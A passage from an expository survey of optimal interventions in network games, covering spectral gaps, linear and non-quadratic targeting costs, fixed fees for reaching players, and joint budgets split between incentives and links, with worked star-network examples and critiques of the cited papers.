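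Even a budget of 125 times ‖b̂‖² is too small for Proposition 2 to guarantee this. With four leaves per hub, the two largest eigenvalues are 2.45 and 2, and a guarantee of 10% would require a budget of about 1,330 times ‖b̂‖². The second component raises one hub and its leaves and lowers the other hub and its leaves, and the network amplifies this almost as much as it amplifies raising everyone. How much the best plan favours one side therefore depends on how unequal the two sides were at the start.

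### What makes the gaps large or small

The budget in Proposition 2 depends on how far apart the two most amplified components are. That distance depends on the spectral gap, λ₁ − λ₂, under complements and on the bottom gap, λₙ₋₁ − λₙ, under substitutes.

An eigenvalue measures how well a pattern u fits the network's links. Among patterns whose squared entries sum to 1, λ₁ is the highest possible value of

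Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

This sum is large when linked players have large entries of the same sign. The second eigenvalue, λ₂, is the highest value of the sum among patterns at right angles to the first component. Since the entries of the first component are all positive in a connected network, the second component must have some negative entries. In a cohesive network, many links then join players with opposite signs, so λ₂ is much lower than λ₁. If the network consists of two communities with few links between them, the second component can be positive in one community and negative in the other. Few links then join players with opposite signs, so λ₂ is nearly as high as λ₁.

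The placement of a single link can change the budget needed for Proposition 2's guarantee by a factor of about ten. Suppose one link connects two copies of the star at β = 0.2. If it joins the two hubs, the two largest eigenvalues are 2.30 and 1.30, and the proposition guarantees 10% accuracy from a budget of 26 times ‖b̂‖². If it joins two leaves, the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.62, and the required budget is 273 times ‖b̂‖².

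The best plan also differs. Suppose the players in one star have standalone returns of 1 and those in the other have returns of 0. With a budget of 40, the planner should put 3% of it into the second component if the link joins the hubs, but 14% if it joins two leaves. This component favours the star with the higher initial returns, so a small spectral gap preserves more of the initial inequality between communities.

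The bottom gap depends on how well the network divides into two sets with the links running between them. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest possible value of the same sum, which is low when a pattern gives linked players opposite signs. The bottom gap is small if a second, quite different division works almost as well as the best one.

Galeotti and colleagues compare two networks that look much alike. In the first, the players can be divided into two sets so that every link runs between the sets. Its smallest eigenvalue is −3 and the next is −1.64, because no other division separates linked players nearly as well. The second network has no such division. Its smallest eigenvalue is −2.62, and a different division gives an eigenvalue of −2.30.

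At β = −0.1, Proposition 2 guarantees 10% accuracy from a budget of about 110 times ‖b̂‖² in the network with the perfect division and about 2,550 times in the other. In Galeotti, Golub and Goyal's calculations of the best plan, the last component dominates even at fairly small budgets in the first network, which has the large bottom gap. In the second, the next-to-last component still has substantial weight when the budget is large, so the planner needs to know each player's status quo return.

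Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) had already shown that the smallest eigenvalue is crucial to whether a game of substitutes has only one equilibrium. Galeotti and colleagues explain that this is because the eigenvalue measures how strongly a push on neighbours in opposite directions reinforces itself. The push dies out if the reinforcement is weak, but if it is strong enough, the game can have several equilibria and the planner cannot be sure which one an intervention will lead to.

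## What happens if costs are not quadratic?

When the cost is the square of the change, the first small change to any player's standalone return costs almost nothing. Raising one player's return by 1 costs 1, but raising four players' returns by 0.25 each costs only 0.25 in total. The planner therefore has a reason to spread the budget across players, whatever the network looks like. If the cost is instead proportional to the size of the change, both plans cost the same, and the planner no longer has this reason to spread the budget.

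The squared cost also makes small budgets look effective. In the star, a budget of 0.01 raises welfare by 0.46 under the squared cost but by only 0.03 under a linear (proportional) cost. A planner who hands out cash or staff time may well face a cost closer to linear.

### With a linear cost, one player gets everything

Suppose the planner wants to maximise welfare in the investment game subject to Σᵢ|bᵢ − b̂ᵢ| ≤ C. Galeotti and colleagues prove in their supplement (Proposition OA3) that the best plan changes only one player's return. In the star with C = 1, the planner should spend the whole budget on the hub. Welfare is then 8.16, compared with 6.98 if the whole budget goes to one leaf and 6.94 if it is split equally.

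The proof is geometric. With two players, the affordable plans form a diamond, and at each corner all the money goes to one player. The plans that yield a given level of welfare lie on an ellipse centred on zero returns, and larger ellipses mean higher welfare. If the best plan were not at a corner, a short straight line could pass through it without leaving the diamond. No plan on this line could be better than the best one, so the whole line would lie on or inside the best plan's ellipse. But a straight line inside an ellipse can touch the edge only at its ends, so the best plan, in the middle of the line, would lie strictly inside its own ellipse, which is impossible.

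Under a squared cost, the diamond becomes a disc. The disc's edge has no straight parts, so the argument no longer rules out plans that split the budget.

In the star network, splitting the budget evenly between the hub and one leaf gives a welfare of 7.38, below the 7.57 average from spending it all on the hub or all on the leaf. Welfare depends on squared actions, so concentrating the budget on one of the two players gives higher welfare on average than splitting it.

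This reasoning fails in the snow-clearing game, where the council wants squared actions to be small. With β = −0.2 and a linear budget of 1, the council should lower each leaf's return by a third and leave the hub alone. This reduces the sum of squared actions from 2.69 to 1.31, compared with 1.98 if the council spends everything on one leaf. The single-target result therefore does not extend to this game, although Galeotti and colleagues remark that their analysis extends easily to general network games.

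### Which player gets the money

Under complements, spending the whole budget on player i raises welfare by

C vᵢ + ½C² cᵢ²

As before, vᵢ is the welfare gained per unit from a small increase in player i's standalone return. Galeotti and colleagues call cᵢ welfare centrality. It is the square root of the sum of all players' squared actions when player i's standalone return is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

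Katz-Bonacich centrality is the sum of the same actions, without squaring them. If only the hub has a standalone return, it chooses 1.136 and each leaf chooses 0.227. The sum of these actions is the hub's Katz-Bonacich centrality, 1.818, while its welfare centrality is 1.203. A leaf has a Katz-Bonacich centrality of 1.364 and a welfare centrality of 1.072.

Squaring gives more weight to effects that fall heavily on a few players. For example, when β = 0.2 and all standalone returns equal 1, a player in a triangle and a player in a ring of four both have a Katz-Bonacich centrality of 1.667. Both also have two links, but the triangle player's welfare centrality is 1.179 and the ring player's is 1.150. The planner should therefore choose someone in the triangle, although the advantage is small.

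The status quo matters more when costs are not quadratic. With a small budget, the planner chooses whom to target by vᵢ, the product of player i's welfare centrality, the overall size of the status quo actions, and the cosine similarity between those actions and the actions that player i's incentive would produce. The planner therefore prefers a player whose influence reaches people who are already active. With a large budget, only welfare centrality matters.

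Suppose one leaf of the star starts with a standalone return of 3 and everyone else starts with 1. The planner should give everything to that leaf if the budget is below 1.56, and everything to the hub if it is above. A small increase in the budget can therefore move all the money from that leaf to the hub. Katz-Bonacich centrality, which does not depend on the status quo, would rank the hub first at every budget.

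When actions are strategic substitutes, the best plan in the investment game still targets one player, but the planner may do better by lowering that player's return than by raising it.

### Costs between linear and quadratic, and beyond

If changing a player's return by y costs |y|ᵖ, with p above 1, each player's change at a small budget is proportional to vᵢ raised to the power 1/(p − 1). With quadratic costs (p = 2), the hub's return rises 1.53 times as much as a leaf's. This ratio is 1.15 for p = 4, 2.33 for p = 1.5 and about 69 for p = 1.1. As p approaches 1, where costs are linear, the plan approaches targeting a single player.

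The squared cost is less special than these figures suggest, because many smooth costs behave like it when changes are small. Proposition OA1 in the supplement covers any cost that meets five conditions:

- It depends only on the changes, not on where returns started.
- It treats all players alike.
- It is zero when nothing changes and never negative.
- Near zero, changing one player's return does not affect the marginal cost of changing another's.
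- It is twice differentiable, and its second derivative at zero is positive for every player.

Near zero, such a cost has no linear part, because a linear part would make it negative for changes in one direction. It also has no cross terms, and its squared terms all have the same weight. The best plan therefore approaches the one for the squared cost as the budget shrinks. The last condition excludes a pure fourth power, because its marginal cost rises too slowly near zero.

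The result does not cover large budgets. Suppose each change costs y² + y⁴, which satisfies all five conditions. In the star, the hub's change is 1.53 times a leaf's at a very small budget, as before. But as the budget grows, the ratio eventually falls to 1.16, whereas under the squared cost it rises to 1.73. The fourth power makes large changes to any one player so expensive that the planner spreads the money more evenly.

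For the method to work at every budget, the cost must depend only on the plan's size, meaning the square root of the sum of squared changes. The planner can then describe a plan by its components instead of its players without changing its cost. Proposition OA2 derives this property by adding a sixth condition, that scaling any plan by a given amount multiplies its cost by the same factor. Only the sum of squared changes, or a multiple of it, satisfies all six conditions. But the solution would be the same for any cost that rises with size, since every budget would then limit the plan's size.

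Assuming that the same change costs the same for every player is a strong assumption for a theory of budgets. If it costs twice as much for the hub as for a leaf, the planner should raise the hub's return by only 0.76 times as much as a leaf's when the budget is small, and by 0.71 times as much when it is very large. The planner can still solve this problem by rescaling each player's change by the square root of its price. The relevant components then come from a matrix that combines the network with the prices, so the planner can no longer choose targets by eigenvector centrality alone.

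### Where a squared cost could come from

Galeotti and colleagues also describe a monetary subsidy scheme whose cost is still quadratic. Each player in the network represents a large population, such as a village, whose members decide whether to adopt a new technology. Members' personal costs of adopting are evenly spread, and adopting is worth more when people in linked villages also adopt. In each village, everyone whose cost is below some cutoff adopts, and the cutoffs satisfy the same equations as the actions in the network game.

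To have the same effect as raising village i's standalone return by yᵢ, the planner pays only the members who would otherwise narrowly decline, giving each just enough to break even. These payments range from almost nothing for someone at the margin to yᵢ for the most reluctant person the planner wants to persuade. A larger yᵢ increases both the number of people paid and the largest payment, so the total is ½yᵢ².

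If the planner raises the hub village's return by 0.1 in the star, the hub's cutoff rises from 1.818 to 1.932. The planner pays members whose costs lie between 1.832 and 1.932, and the total bill is 0.005.

The scheme requires the planner to know every individual's cost. Members have good reason to overstate it, because someone with a cost of 1, who would adopt without payment, could claim a cost of 1.93 and collect almost 0.1. If the planner can't tell people apart and has to pay every adopter in the village 0.1, the bill is 0.193, almost 40 times as much as when the planner knows each person's cost, so the first small change is no longer nearly free. The budget then works like the one in Dasaratha and Shah.

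The supplement also values the outcome incorrectly. It uses half the sum of squared cutoffs, as in the investment game, which would be right if every adopter enjoyed the higher return. But under this scheme, people who would adopt anyway receive no payment, and those who are paid only break even. The payoffs in village i therefore add up to ½(aᵢ − yᵢ)², and the planner gains only through spillovers. With this measure, a small budget should change the hub's return by 1.97 times as much as a leaf's, instead of 1.53.

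*Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) drops the assumption that the planner knows private costs. The planner questions one player at a time, gathers some information from that player's neighbourhood, and adjusts prices after each report. Players may lie to move prices in their favour, so the planner withholds information about the network to encourage honest reports. A player's benefit from spillovers depends on network position, so a player who doesn't know the network can't tell whether to exaggerate or understate. Every player faces the same prices, so the method helps to set a general subsidy but not to choose targets.

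### When the planner wants total activity

The best plan depends on the planner's objective as well as the cost. Suppose the planner wants to maximize total activity, which rises by Σᵢ Kᵢyᵢ, where Kᵢ is player i's Katz-Bonacich centrality and yᵢ is the change in that player's return. Under the squared cost, the planner equates each player's marginal gain Kᵢ with a marginal cost proportional to yᵢ, so each player's change should be proportional to their centrality. Unlike the plan for welfare, this plan keeps the same proportions at every budget and does not depend on standalone returns. If all players have the same total strength of links, they all receive the same change.

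The table shows the increase in the star's total activity from a budget of 1.

| How the planner spends the budget | Squared cost | Linear cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the hub | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Equally | 2.95 | 1.48 |
| In proportion to Katz-Bonacich centrality | 2.98 | 1.50 |

Knowing the network helps little under the squared cost, because splitting the budget equally does almost as well as the best plan. Under the linear cost, knowing the network adds 0.34, the difference between targeting the hub and treating everyone equally.

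*Optimal targeting strategies in a network under complementarities* (Demange, 2017) studies a planner who wants to increase total activity. *Optimal targeting strategy in a network under positive externalities* (Demange, 2015) describes the setting in more detail. The planner has a fixed amount to hand out, so the cost is linear. If players respond linearly to their neighbours, the planner should give the whole amount to a player with the highest Katz-Bonacich centrality. When links run one way, this centrality must count the walks by which a player influences others, so the best target may not be the most active player.

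The plan becomes more extreme if the planner can also take resources away. In the star, the planner could take 3 from each leaf and give the hub 9. The hub would then choose an effort of 10 and the leaves would choose zero, raising total activity from 5.91 to 10 with no net spending. With a squared cost, the same changes would cost 108, which is prohibitive.

Such results depend partly on players responding linearly to their neighbours' activity. Demange also considers players who respond less and less to each further increase in that activity. The planner then has to consider how much the targets' influence overlaps as well as how influential each one is, because money spent on two targets who influence the same people is partly wasted. Spreading the money can therefore be best even when costs are linear. The best plan is also harder to compute, because a larger budget may mean giving some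 players less.

### A fixed cost for each player reached

Finding a player, negotiating and monitoring an agreement may cost the same however large the incentive is. Suppose reaching each player costs a fee f from the budget, on top of the squared cost of changing that player's return. If the planner reaches s players, C − fs is left for incentives, and total activity rises by the square root of

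(C − fs) × (sum of Kᵢ² over the players reached)

For any number of players to target, the planner should pick those with the highest Katz-Bonacich centrality. The planner then only has to compare the best single player, the best pair, and so on, which is quick even in a large network.

The problem is harder when the planner pays for effort, because players' payments then depend on one another. *Costly agreement-based transfers and targeting on networks with synergies* (Belhaj, Deroïan and Safi, 2020, the working paper version of their 2023 article on costly agreements) studies contracts that reward only effort beyond what a player would have made without intervention. Player i receives wᵢ for each extra unit. The extra efforts are Mw, so total payments are w′Mw. This is again quadratic, but it includes cross terms because one player's contract makes others work harder and earn more.

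If contracts cost nothing to arrange, the planner should offer everyone the same rate, because the higher cost of paying a central player exactly offsets that player's greater influence. In the star with a budget of 1, every player receives 0.41 per extra unit of effort. The hub earns 0.31 in total and each leaf earns 0.23, and total activity rises by 2.43.

If the planner contracts only with a group S, the best rates generally differ within the group, but they are always positive. All members therefore accept, whatever the others do. Total activity rises by

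√(C × a_S′(M_SS)⁻¹a_S)

when all standalone returns are 1. The second factor is the group's intercentrality, so for a given number of players, the best group to pay is the same as the best group to remove. With only one contract to offer, the planner should choose the key player.

Belhaj and colleagues subtract the cost of contracting from total effort. If this cost comes out of the budget instead, C − fs replaces C in the formula. The table shows which players the planner should reach in the star when the budget is 1.

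| Players reached | Fee per player, squared cost | Fee per player, payment for extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Below 0.129 | Below 0.112 |
| The hub and two leaves | 0.129 to 0.173 | 0.112 to 0.145 |
| The hub and one leaf | 0.173 to 0.265 | 0.145 to 0.204 |
| The hub alone | 0.265 to 1 | 0.204 to 1 |

These thresholds rise in proportion to the budget, so a planner with a budget of 10 instead of 1 would pay a fee ten times as high before leaving anyone out.

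The best group to target may exclude the most central player. For example, if five players are in a line and β = 0.2, the middle player is the most active and the best single choice. But a planner with two contracts should choose the second and fourth players, who together are linked to everyone else. *Group targeting under networked synergies*, by Belhaj and Deroïan, likewise finds that a planner offering public contracts may leave out central players.

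The size of the best group can also jump. Belhaj and colleagues give an example in which a central player has links to three intermediaries, each of whom has one further contact. At β = 0.2, as the cost per contract rises, the planner switches from contracting with the three intermediaries to contracting with the central player alone, and no cost per contract makes a pair the best choice.

Finding the best group is NP-hard. When spillovers are weak, the best group of a given size is the one whose members are involved in the most links, which leaves the fewest links among the other players. This amounts to the well-known hard problem of finding the most densely linked group of a given size, in a network where two players are linked exactly when they are not linked in the original.

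Choosing players one at a time still works well if the number of contracts is fixed. The 63% guarantee for removals also applies to the group's intercentrality, and because the gain in activity depends on the square root of intercentrality, the planner gets at least 79% of the best gain. In simulations by Belhaj and colleagues on random networks of 16 players, the average loss was below 1% in every setting. Guarantees can be weaker in other problems with a cap on numbers. *Revealing Positive and Negative Role Models to Help People Make Good Decisions* (2026) considers a planner who can make only a limited number of good role models visible, and proves that no fast method can guarantee more than 63% of the best welfare unless P = NP.

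Fixed fees also complicate the welfare objective, even under the squared cost. If the planner has a large budget but can target only k players, it must find the k players whose incentives the network can amplify most when changed together. This is a form of sparse principal component analysis, which is NP-hard in general. Targeting the k players with the highest eigenvector centrality can miss the best group, because those players may have few links to one another.

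## How should one budget be divided between incentives and links?

A ministry that wants more research can subsidise firms or help them to work together, and it may have to pay for both from the same budget. Kor, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks*, add links to the problem that Galeotti and colleagues solved for a fixed network. The planner chooses standalone returns b and a network G to

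maximise ½Σᵢ aᵢ², subject to κ‖G − Ĝ‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² ≤ C

Here Ĝ is the original network, ‖G − Ĝ‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the entries of its matrix, and κ is the price of changing links relative to changing incentives. Each link appears twice in the matrix, once for each end, so strengthening one link by x costs 2κx². If κ is infinite, the network stays fixed.

Each link's strength must lie between zero and a cap. When efforts are complements, the cap must be below 1/(β(n − 1)) for n players, which is 1.67 for four players at β = 0.2. Otherwise, the planner could strengthen links until effort grew without bound.

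### What a link is worth next to an incentive

As before, let vᵢ be the welfare gained per unit from a small increase in player i's standalone return. Changing the link between i and j acts like changing both players' standalone returns, so a small increase in the link changes welfare by β(vᵢaⱼ + vⱼaᵢ) per unit.

At the best plan, the last bit of money brings in the same welfare wherever it goes. If yᵢ is the change in player i's return and μ is the shadow price, this means vᵢ = 2μyᵢ for incentives and β(vᵢaⱼ + vⱼaᵢ) = 4κμ(gᵢⱼ − ĝᵢⱼ) for links. Combining the two conditions removes the shadow price:

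gᵢⱼ − ĝᵢⱼ = (β/2κ)(yᵢaⱼ + yⱼaᵢ)

The rule uses the players' actions after the intervention and holds for any link that ends up strictly between zero and the cap. Under this rule, the planner changes a link only if it also changes the incentive of at least one of the two players, and it changes the link most when the other player is very active.

Suppose the planner has a budget of 1 for the star, with κ = 1 and a cap of 1.5. The best plan raises the hub's return by 0.51 and each leaf's by 0.33. It also strengthens each of the hub's links by 0.22 and adds links of strength 0.15 between the leaves. The plan spends 41% of the budget on links. Welfare rises from 4.44 to 12.3, compared with 10.1 if the planner can change only incentives.

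### The eigenvector-product rule

The rule becomes simpler if all standalone returns start at zero, so that nobody acts without an intervention. Kor and colleagues solve this case in two stages. The planner first chooses a network and pays for it, which leaves

R = C − κ‖G − Ĝ‖²

for incentives. With the network settled, the planner should put all of R into the component that the network amplifies most. Welfare is then

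½R/(1 − βλ)²

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the new network under complements and the smallest under substitutes. What remains is to choose the network that makes this expression as large as possible, bearing in mind that every change to a link reduces R.

Let u be the eigenvector that belongs to λ, scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. Strengthening the link between i and j by a small amount x raises λ by 2uᵢuⱼx, which raises welfare by a proportion 4βuᵢuⱼx/(1 − βλ). The extra spending lowers welfare by a proportion 4κ(gᵢⱼ − ĝᵢⱼ)x/R. Setting the two equal gives

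gᵢⱼ − ĝᵢⱼ = βR uᵢuⱼ / (κ(1 − βλ))

Each link therefore changes in proportion to the product of its two players' eigenvector entries. Under complements, all entries are positive, so the planner strengthens every link, especially those between central players. Under substitutes, some entries are positive and others negative, which divides the players into two groups. The planner strengthens links between the groups and weakens links within them.

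Kor and colleagues write that the planner in this case spends the entire budget on the network, but their equations rule this out. If R were zero, nobody would have any reason to act and welfare would be zero.

A 2022 draft by Kor and colleagues gives a four-player example in which κ = 0.5, β = −0.2, C = 1.5 and the cap is 1. The eigenvector of the best network has entries 0.642 and 0.232 for players 1 and 2, and −0.567 and −0.461 for players 3 and 4.

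| Link | Product of entries | Strength before | Strength after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.149 | 0.6 | 0.493 | −0.107 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.261 | 0.3 | 0.112 | −0.188 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.364 | 0.7 | 0.962 | 0.262 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.296 | 0.7 | 0.913 | 0.213 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.132 | 0.7 | 0.795 | 0.095 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.107 | 0.3 | 0.377 | 0.077 |

Each link change is −0.72 times the product. These changes cost about 0.18, which leaves 1.32 for incentives. Welfare is 1.23, compared with 1.09 if the planner spends the whole budget on incentives and leaves the network unchanged.

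The best network satisfies the rule, but the rule does not give that network directly because it uses the new network's eigenvector entries. Player 2's entry in the original network's eigenvector is only 0.02, so a planner who used that eigenvector would have left player 2's links almost unchanged.

When standalone returns start at zero, the budget also has increasing returns. For any given network, welfare rises linearly with the budget, but a larger budget lets the planner move to a network where it rises faster. In the example, the shadow price (the welfare gained per extra unit of budget) is 0.73 at a budget near zero, 0.93 at 1.5, and 1.39 at 6. With the network fixed, it would stay at 0.73. A planner responsible for two such groups would therefore do better to spend everything on one than to split the money equally.

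*Optimal Intervention on Weighted Networks via Edge Centrality* (Li, Eliassi-Rad and Zhang, 2023) arrives at the same product from a different problem, slowing an epidemic by reducing travel between places. The aim is to lower the network's largest eigenvalue, with a limit on the total reduction in link strength. Because this cost is linear, the method targets particular links rather than spreading small changes over all of them. At each step, it picks the links with the highest products, moves part of the way towards a network without them, and recalculates. In simulated epidemics on eleven networks, it improved on the alternatives by 25.5% on average.

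The problem Li and colleagues study is also easier to solve, because the measure they minimise is convex in the link strengths, so their step-by-step method ends at the best network. The planner in the joint problem wants to increase amplification, and a step-by-step method may stop at a network that no small change can improve but that is far from the best.

### Small budgets

The share of a small budget that should go to links depends on whether people are already active. If standalone returns start at zero, a small budget produces incentives and actions that are both proportional to its square root. A link's value depends on the product of the two, so the change in each link is proportional to the budget, and the cost of that change is proportional to the budget squared. The share spent on links therefore approaches zero as the budget does. In the star with κ = 1 and β = 0.2, links receive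 0.06% of a budget of 0.01.

This result does not carry over to players who are already active, because a stronger link then has value even before the planner changes any incentives. With a small budget C, the planner gains approximately

Σᵢ vᵢyᵢ + Σ ℓᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the change in a link and ℓᵢⱼ = β(vᵢaⱼ + vⱼaᵢ) is its value per unit. The second sum counts each pair of players once. The cost is Σyᵢ² + 2κΣxᵢⱼ², so the planner should set yᵢ in proportion to vᵢ and xᵢⱼ in proportion to ℓᵢⱼ/2κ. Spending on incentives and on links is then in the ratio

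Σvᵢ² to Σℓᵢⱼ²/2κ

In the star with all standalone returns at 1, vᵢ is 2.996 for the hub and 1.963 for a leaf, and the squares sum to 20.5 over all players. A link between the hub and a leaf is worth 1.531 per unit, and a link between two leaves is worth 1.071. There are three of each, so with κ = 1 the second sum is 5.2. About 20% of even the smallest budget should therefore go to links, provided the cap leaves room to strengthen them.

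By the same calculation, the planner spends only about 0.2% of a small budget on links when β = −0.2. The planner would most like to weaken links between leaves, but the star has none.

The answer also depends heavily on κ. With complements, links would take about half of a small budget if κ were 0.25, and 2.5% if it were 10. Dasaratha and Shah point out that any comparison of the two instruments depends on a relative-cost parameter when the planner changes the network directly. This parameter is hard to measure because it relates the cost of changing the strength of a collaboration to the cost of changing the return to effort.

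If no link can be stronger than 1, the hub's links are already at the cap, so the planner can build links only between leaves. The table shows the best plan for this case when κ = 1, β = 0.2 and standalone returns are 1.

| Budget | Strength of each link between leaves | Share of budget spent on links | Welfare | Welfare with incentives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% | 4.93 | 4.91 |
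| 1 | 0.17 | 17% | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 60% | 50.0 | 30.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 6% | 427 | 167 |

As the budget grows, the share spent on links rises at first because stronger incentives and stronger links make each other more valuable. The share peaks at a budget of 10, when the network is complete. All further money goes to incentives, so the share then falls towards zero.

### The best networks for large budgets

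The caps limit what the planner can spend on links, so the cost of changing the network becomes a negligible share of the budget as the budget grows. Welfare is then close to ½C/(1 − βλ)², and the planner should choose the network that amplifies incentives most, regardless of the original network.

Under complements, Kor and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue is highest in the complete network with every link at the cap. For the player with the largest eigenvector entry, the sum of the neighbours' entries, weighted by link strength, equals the largest eigenvalue times that player's entry. This sum is at most n − 1 times the cap times the same entry, so the eigenvalue is at most n − 1 times the cap. Only the complete network with every link at the cap reaches this limit.

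Under substitutes, the best network divides the players into two groups as equal in size as possible and links each player to everyone in the other group and no one in their own. This is called a balanced complete bipartite network. The proof starts with any network and divides the players by the sign of their entries in the last eigenvector. Removing the links within each group and filling in those between groups can only lower the smallest eigenvalue. With a cap of 1 and groups of p and q players, that eigenvalue is −√(pq), which is lowest when the groups are equal.

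For the star with a cap of 1, the planner creates the best network under complements by adding the three missing links. Under substitutes, the best network is a ring of four, so the planner cuts the hub's link to one leaf and links that leaf to the other two.

These results apply only beyond some budget, and the best network can change unevenly as the budget grows toward that level. Kor and colleagues simulate a star of eight players whose links start at half the cap, with κ = 0.25. Under complements, with β = 0.05, every link grows steadily and the network is complete by a budget of 40. Under substitutes, with β = −0.05, some of the hub's links first weaken and later strengthen. The best network then jumps from one division of the players to another, separating one from seven at a budget of 34, two from six at 35, three from five at 43, and four from four at 59.

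A planner who receives the money in instalments could thus build links that a later plan would remove. But the last of these jumps matters little because, for the same spending on incentives, the even division eventually produces only 1.6% more welfare than the division into three and five.

When standalone returns start far from zero, the simpler problem in which they start at zero still gives bounds on the best welfare. Kor and colleagues show that if the budget C is at least ‖b̂‖², the best welfare lies between the simpler problem's values at budgets of (√C − ‖b̂‖)² and (√C + ‖b̂‖)². The gap closes slowly as the budget grows. In the star with κ = 1 and a cap of 1, their bound guarantees that the simpler solution comes within 10% of the best welfare only once the budget reaches about 7,000.

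### When effort cannot be negative

The result for substitutes depends on players being able to choose negative actions. In the four-player example, players 1 and 2 choose 1.01 and 0.36, while players 3 and 4 choose −0.89 and −0.72. Linking the two groups is useful because, under substitutes, a neighbour's negative action leads a player to choose a higher action.

When efforts are substitutes and cannot fall below zero, neighbours can only discourage a player, so nobody exerts more effort than they would in a network with no links. In the investment game, the best network for a large budget would therefore have no links. Whether the planner should build links between two groups or cut every link depends on whether a negative action makes sense.

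### Finding the best division is hard

Even where negative actions make sense, the planner must still decide who belongs in which group. If everyone starts with the same standalone return, every balanced division gives the same welfare for a given amount left for incentives. The best division is therefore the cheapest to create, which is the one with the most existing link strength between the groups.

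The four players in the example can be divided into two pairs in three ways. Pairing players 1 and 2 leaves a total strength of 2.4 between the pairs, and the new network costs 1.21. The other two divisions leave totals of 2.3 and 1.9 and cost 1.41 and 2.21, respectively.

With many players, the planner cannot check every division. Kor and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard by relating it to the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a network in two so that the total strength of the links between the sides is as large as possible. The sides in that problem can differ in size, but adding as many unconnected players as there are real ones makes it possible to balance any division without changing the strength between the sides. A quick method for finding the best balanced division would therefore also solve the maximum cut problem.

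Kor and colleagues call for approximate methods, and computer scientists have already developed some for balanced divisions. The best known method guarantees 87.76% of the largest possible strength between the sides, according to Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *MAX BISECTION might be harder to approximate than MAX CUT*. They show that the approach behind this method cannot quite match the best guarantee for the maximum cut problem, about 87.86%.

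The first guarantee is good enough for the planner. Each unit of strength between the groups saves 4κ times the cap, so a division with 87.76% of the largest possible strength costs more than the best division by at most 0.49κ times the product of the cap and that largest strength. This gap does not grow with the budget, so the difficulty of finding the best division matters least when the budget is large, which is when the planner should aim for a balanced division.

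### How much welfare links add

For a very large budget, the ratio of welfare under a joint intervention to welfare under incentives alone approaches

((1 − βλ̂)/(1 − βλ*))²

where λ̂ belongs to the original network and λ* to the best one. For the star with a cap of 1, this is 2.67 at β = 0.2 but only 1.19 at β = −0.2.

The ratio rises quickly with the strength of spillovers. At β = 0.3, adding the same three links to the star multiplies welfare by 23, because the complete network is then close to the point where effort grows without bound.

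Kor and colleagues note that the limit does not depend on κ or on the original standalone returns. They conclude that the relative cost of links has a limited effect on welfare, but this conclusion applies only to very large budgets. Completing the star costs 6κ, so a planner with a budget of 10 can complete it and have 4 left for incentives if κ is 1, but cannot complete it if κ is 2.

### Who gains

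When the budget is large, each player's payoff is proportional to the square of their eigenvector entry. In the star with incentives alone, the hub's payoff therefore approaches three times a leaf's. A joint intervention with complements leads to the complete network, where all players have the same entry and so the same payoff.

This equality can come partly at the expense of the best-connected player. In the star with a budget of 10, κ = 1 and a cap of 1, incentives alone give the hub a payoff of 13.5 and each leaf 5.7. A joint intervention gives everyone 12.5, which more than doubles each leaf's payoff but leaves the hub worse off than under incentives alone.

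When players' actions are substitutes, payoffs also become equal if the number of players is even. If the number is odd, each member of the smaller group receives more than each member of the larger one. With five players, each member of the group of two receives 1.5 times as much as each member of the group of three, but the difference becomes negligible in large networks.

At moderate budgets, a joint intervention can increase inequality. Kor and colleagues show this with five players whose total link strengths are nearly equal, between 0.96 and 1.05. Standalone returns start at zero, β is 0.15 and the cap is 1. They give κ as 0.5, but the network they report for a budget of 4 is optimal only if κ is 0.25. Their printed payoff shares don't match that network either, so the table shows shares calculated from the network.

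| Player | Share of total payoff, incentives only | Share of total payoff, joint intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 21.1% |

The cap explains why players 1 and 4 lose ground. The link between them is the strongest in the original network, at 0.63, so it reaches the cap after rising by only 0.37. Most other links rise by 0.55 or more.

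The Theil index, a common measure of inequality, rises from 0.00114 to 0.00185. But the largest share falls slightly, from 21.7% to 21.1%, so the example does not support the paper's stronger claim that inequality rises by every standard measure. Every player's payoff is also more than 40% higher than under incentives alone. Once the budget reaches 8, the network is complete and payoffs are equal.

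A planner who can change only incentives may have to give up a good deal of welfare to make payoffs equal. In the star with β = 0.2 and standalone returns that start at zero, the planner must give each leaf twice the incentive given to the hub, which lowers welfare by 18% at any budget. A planner who can also complete the network loses nothing once the budget is large enough, because the plan that maximises welfare then also makes payoffs equal.

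### Changing only links, and other costs

If the planner can change only links, welfare has an upper limit. In the star with a cap of 1 and κ = 1, completing the network costs 6 and raises welfare from 4.44 to 12.5. Spending more on links cannot raise it further. Spending the same 6 on incentives alone would raise welfare to 22.6.

Kor and colleagues study this case without a budget, reasoning that the planner can spend only so much on links. They find the best network when spillovers are very weak, in which case welfare changes by approximately β times the sum of gᵢⱼb̂ᵢb̂ⱼ over all entries of the matrix. The planner should therefore link players whose standalone returns have the same sign under complements and opposite signs under substitutes. If all returns are positive, as in the star, the best network is complete under complements and empty under substitutes. At β = −0.2, cutting the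 star's three links raises welfare from 1.34 to 2.

The optimal networks for large budgets stay the same under many other objectives, such as maximising the lowest payoff. These objectives treat all players alike, rise with each payoff and are concave, so they never favour inequality for its own sake. Under complements, the complete network gives the highest total payoff and divides it equally, so no other network can do better. The same holds for the balanced bipartite network under substitutes if the number of players is even.

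They also stay the same if the cost of links takes another continuous form, such as one proportional to the size of each change, because the caps still limit the total. At moderate budgets, however, the form of the cost matters. If each link has its own price κᵢⱼ and standalone returns start at zero, the change in a link is proportional to uᵢuⱼ/κᵢⱼ instead of uᵢuⱼ. A link between two central players may then change less than a cheaper one between players at the edge of the network.

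## Is it better to pay for effort or for links when people choose their own links?

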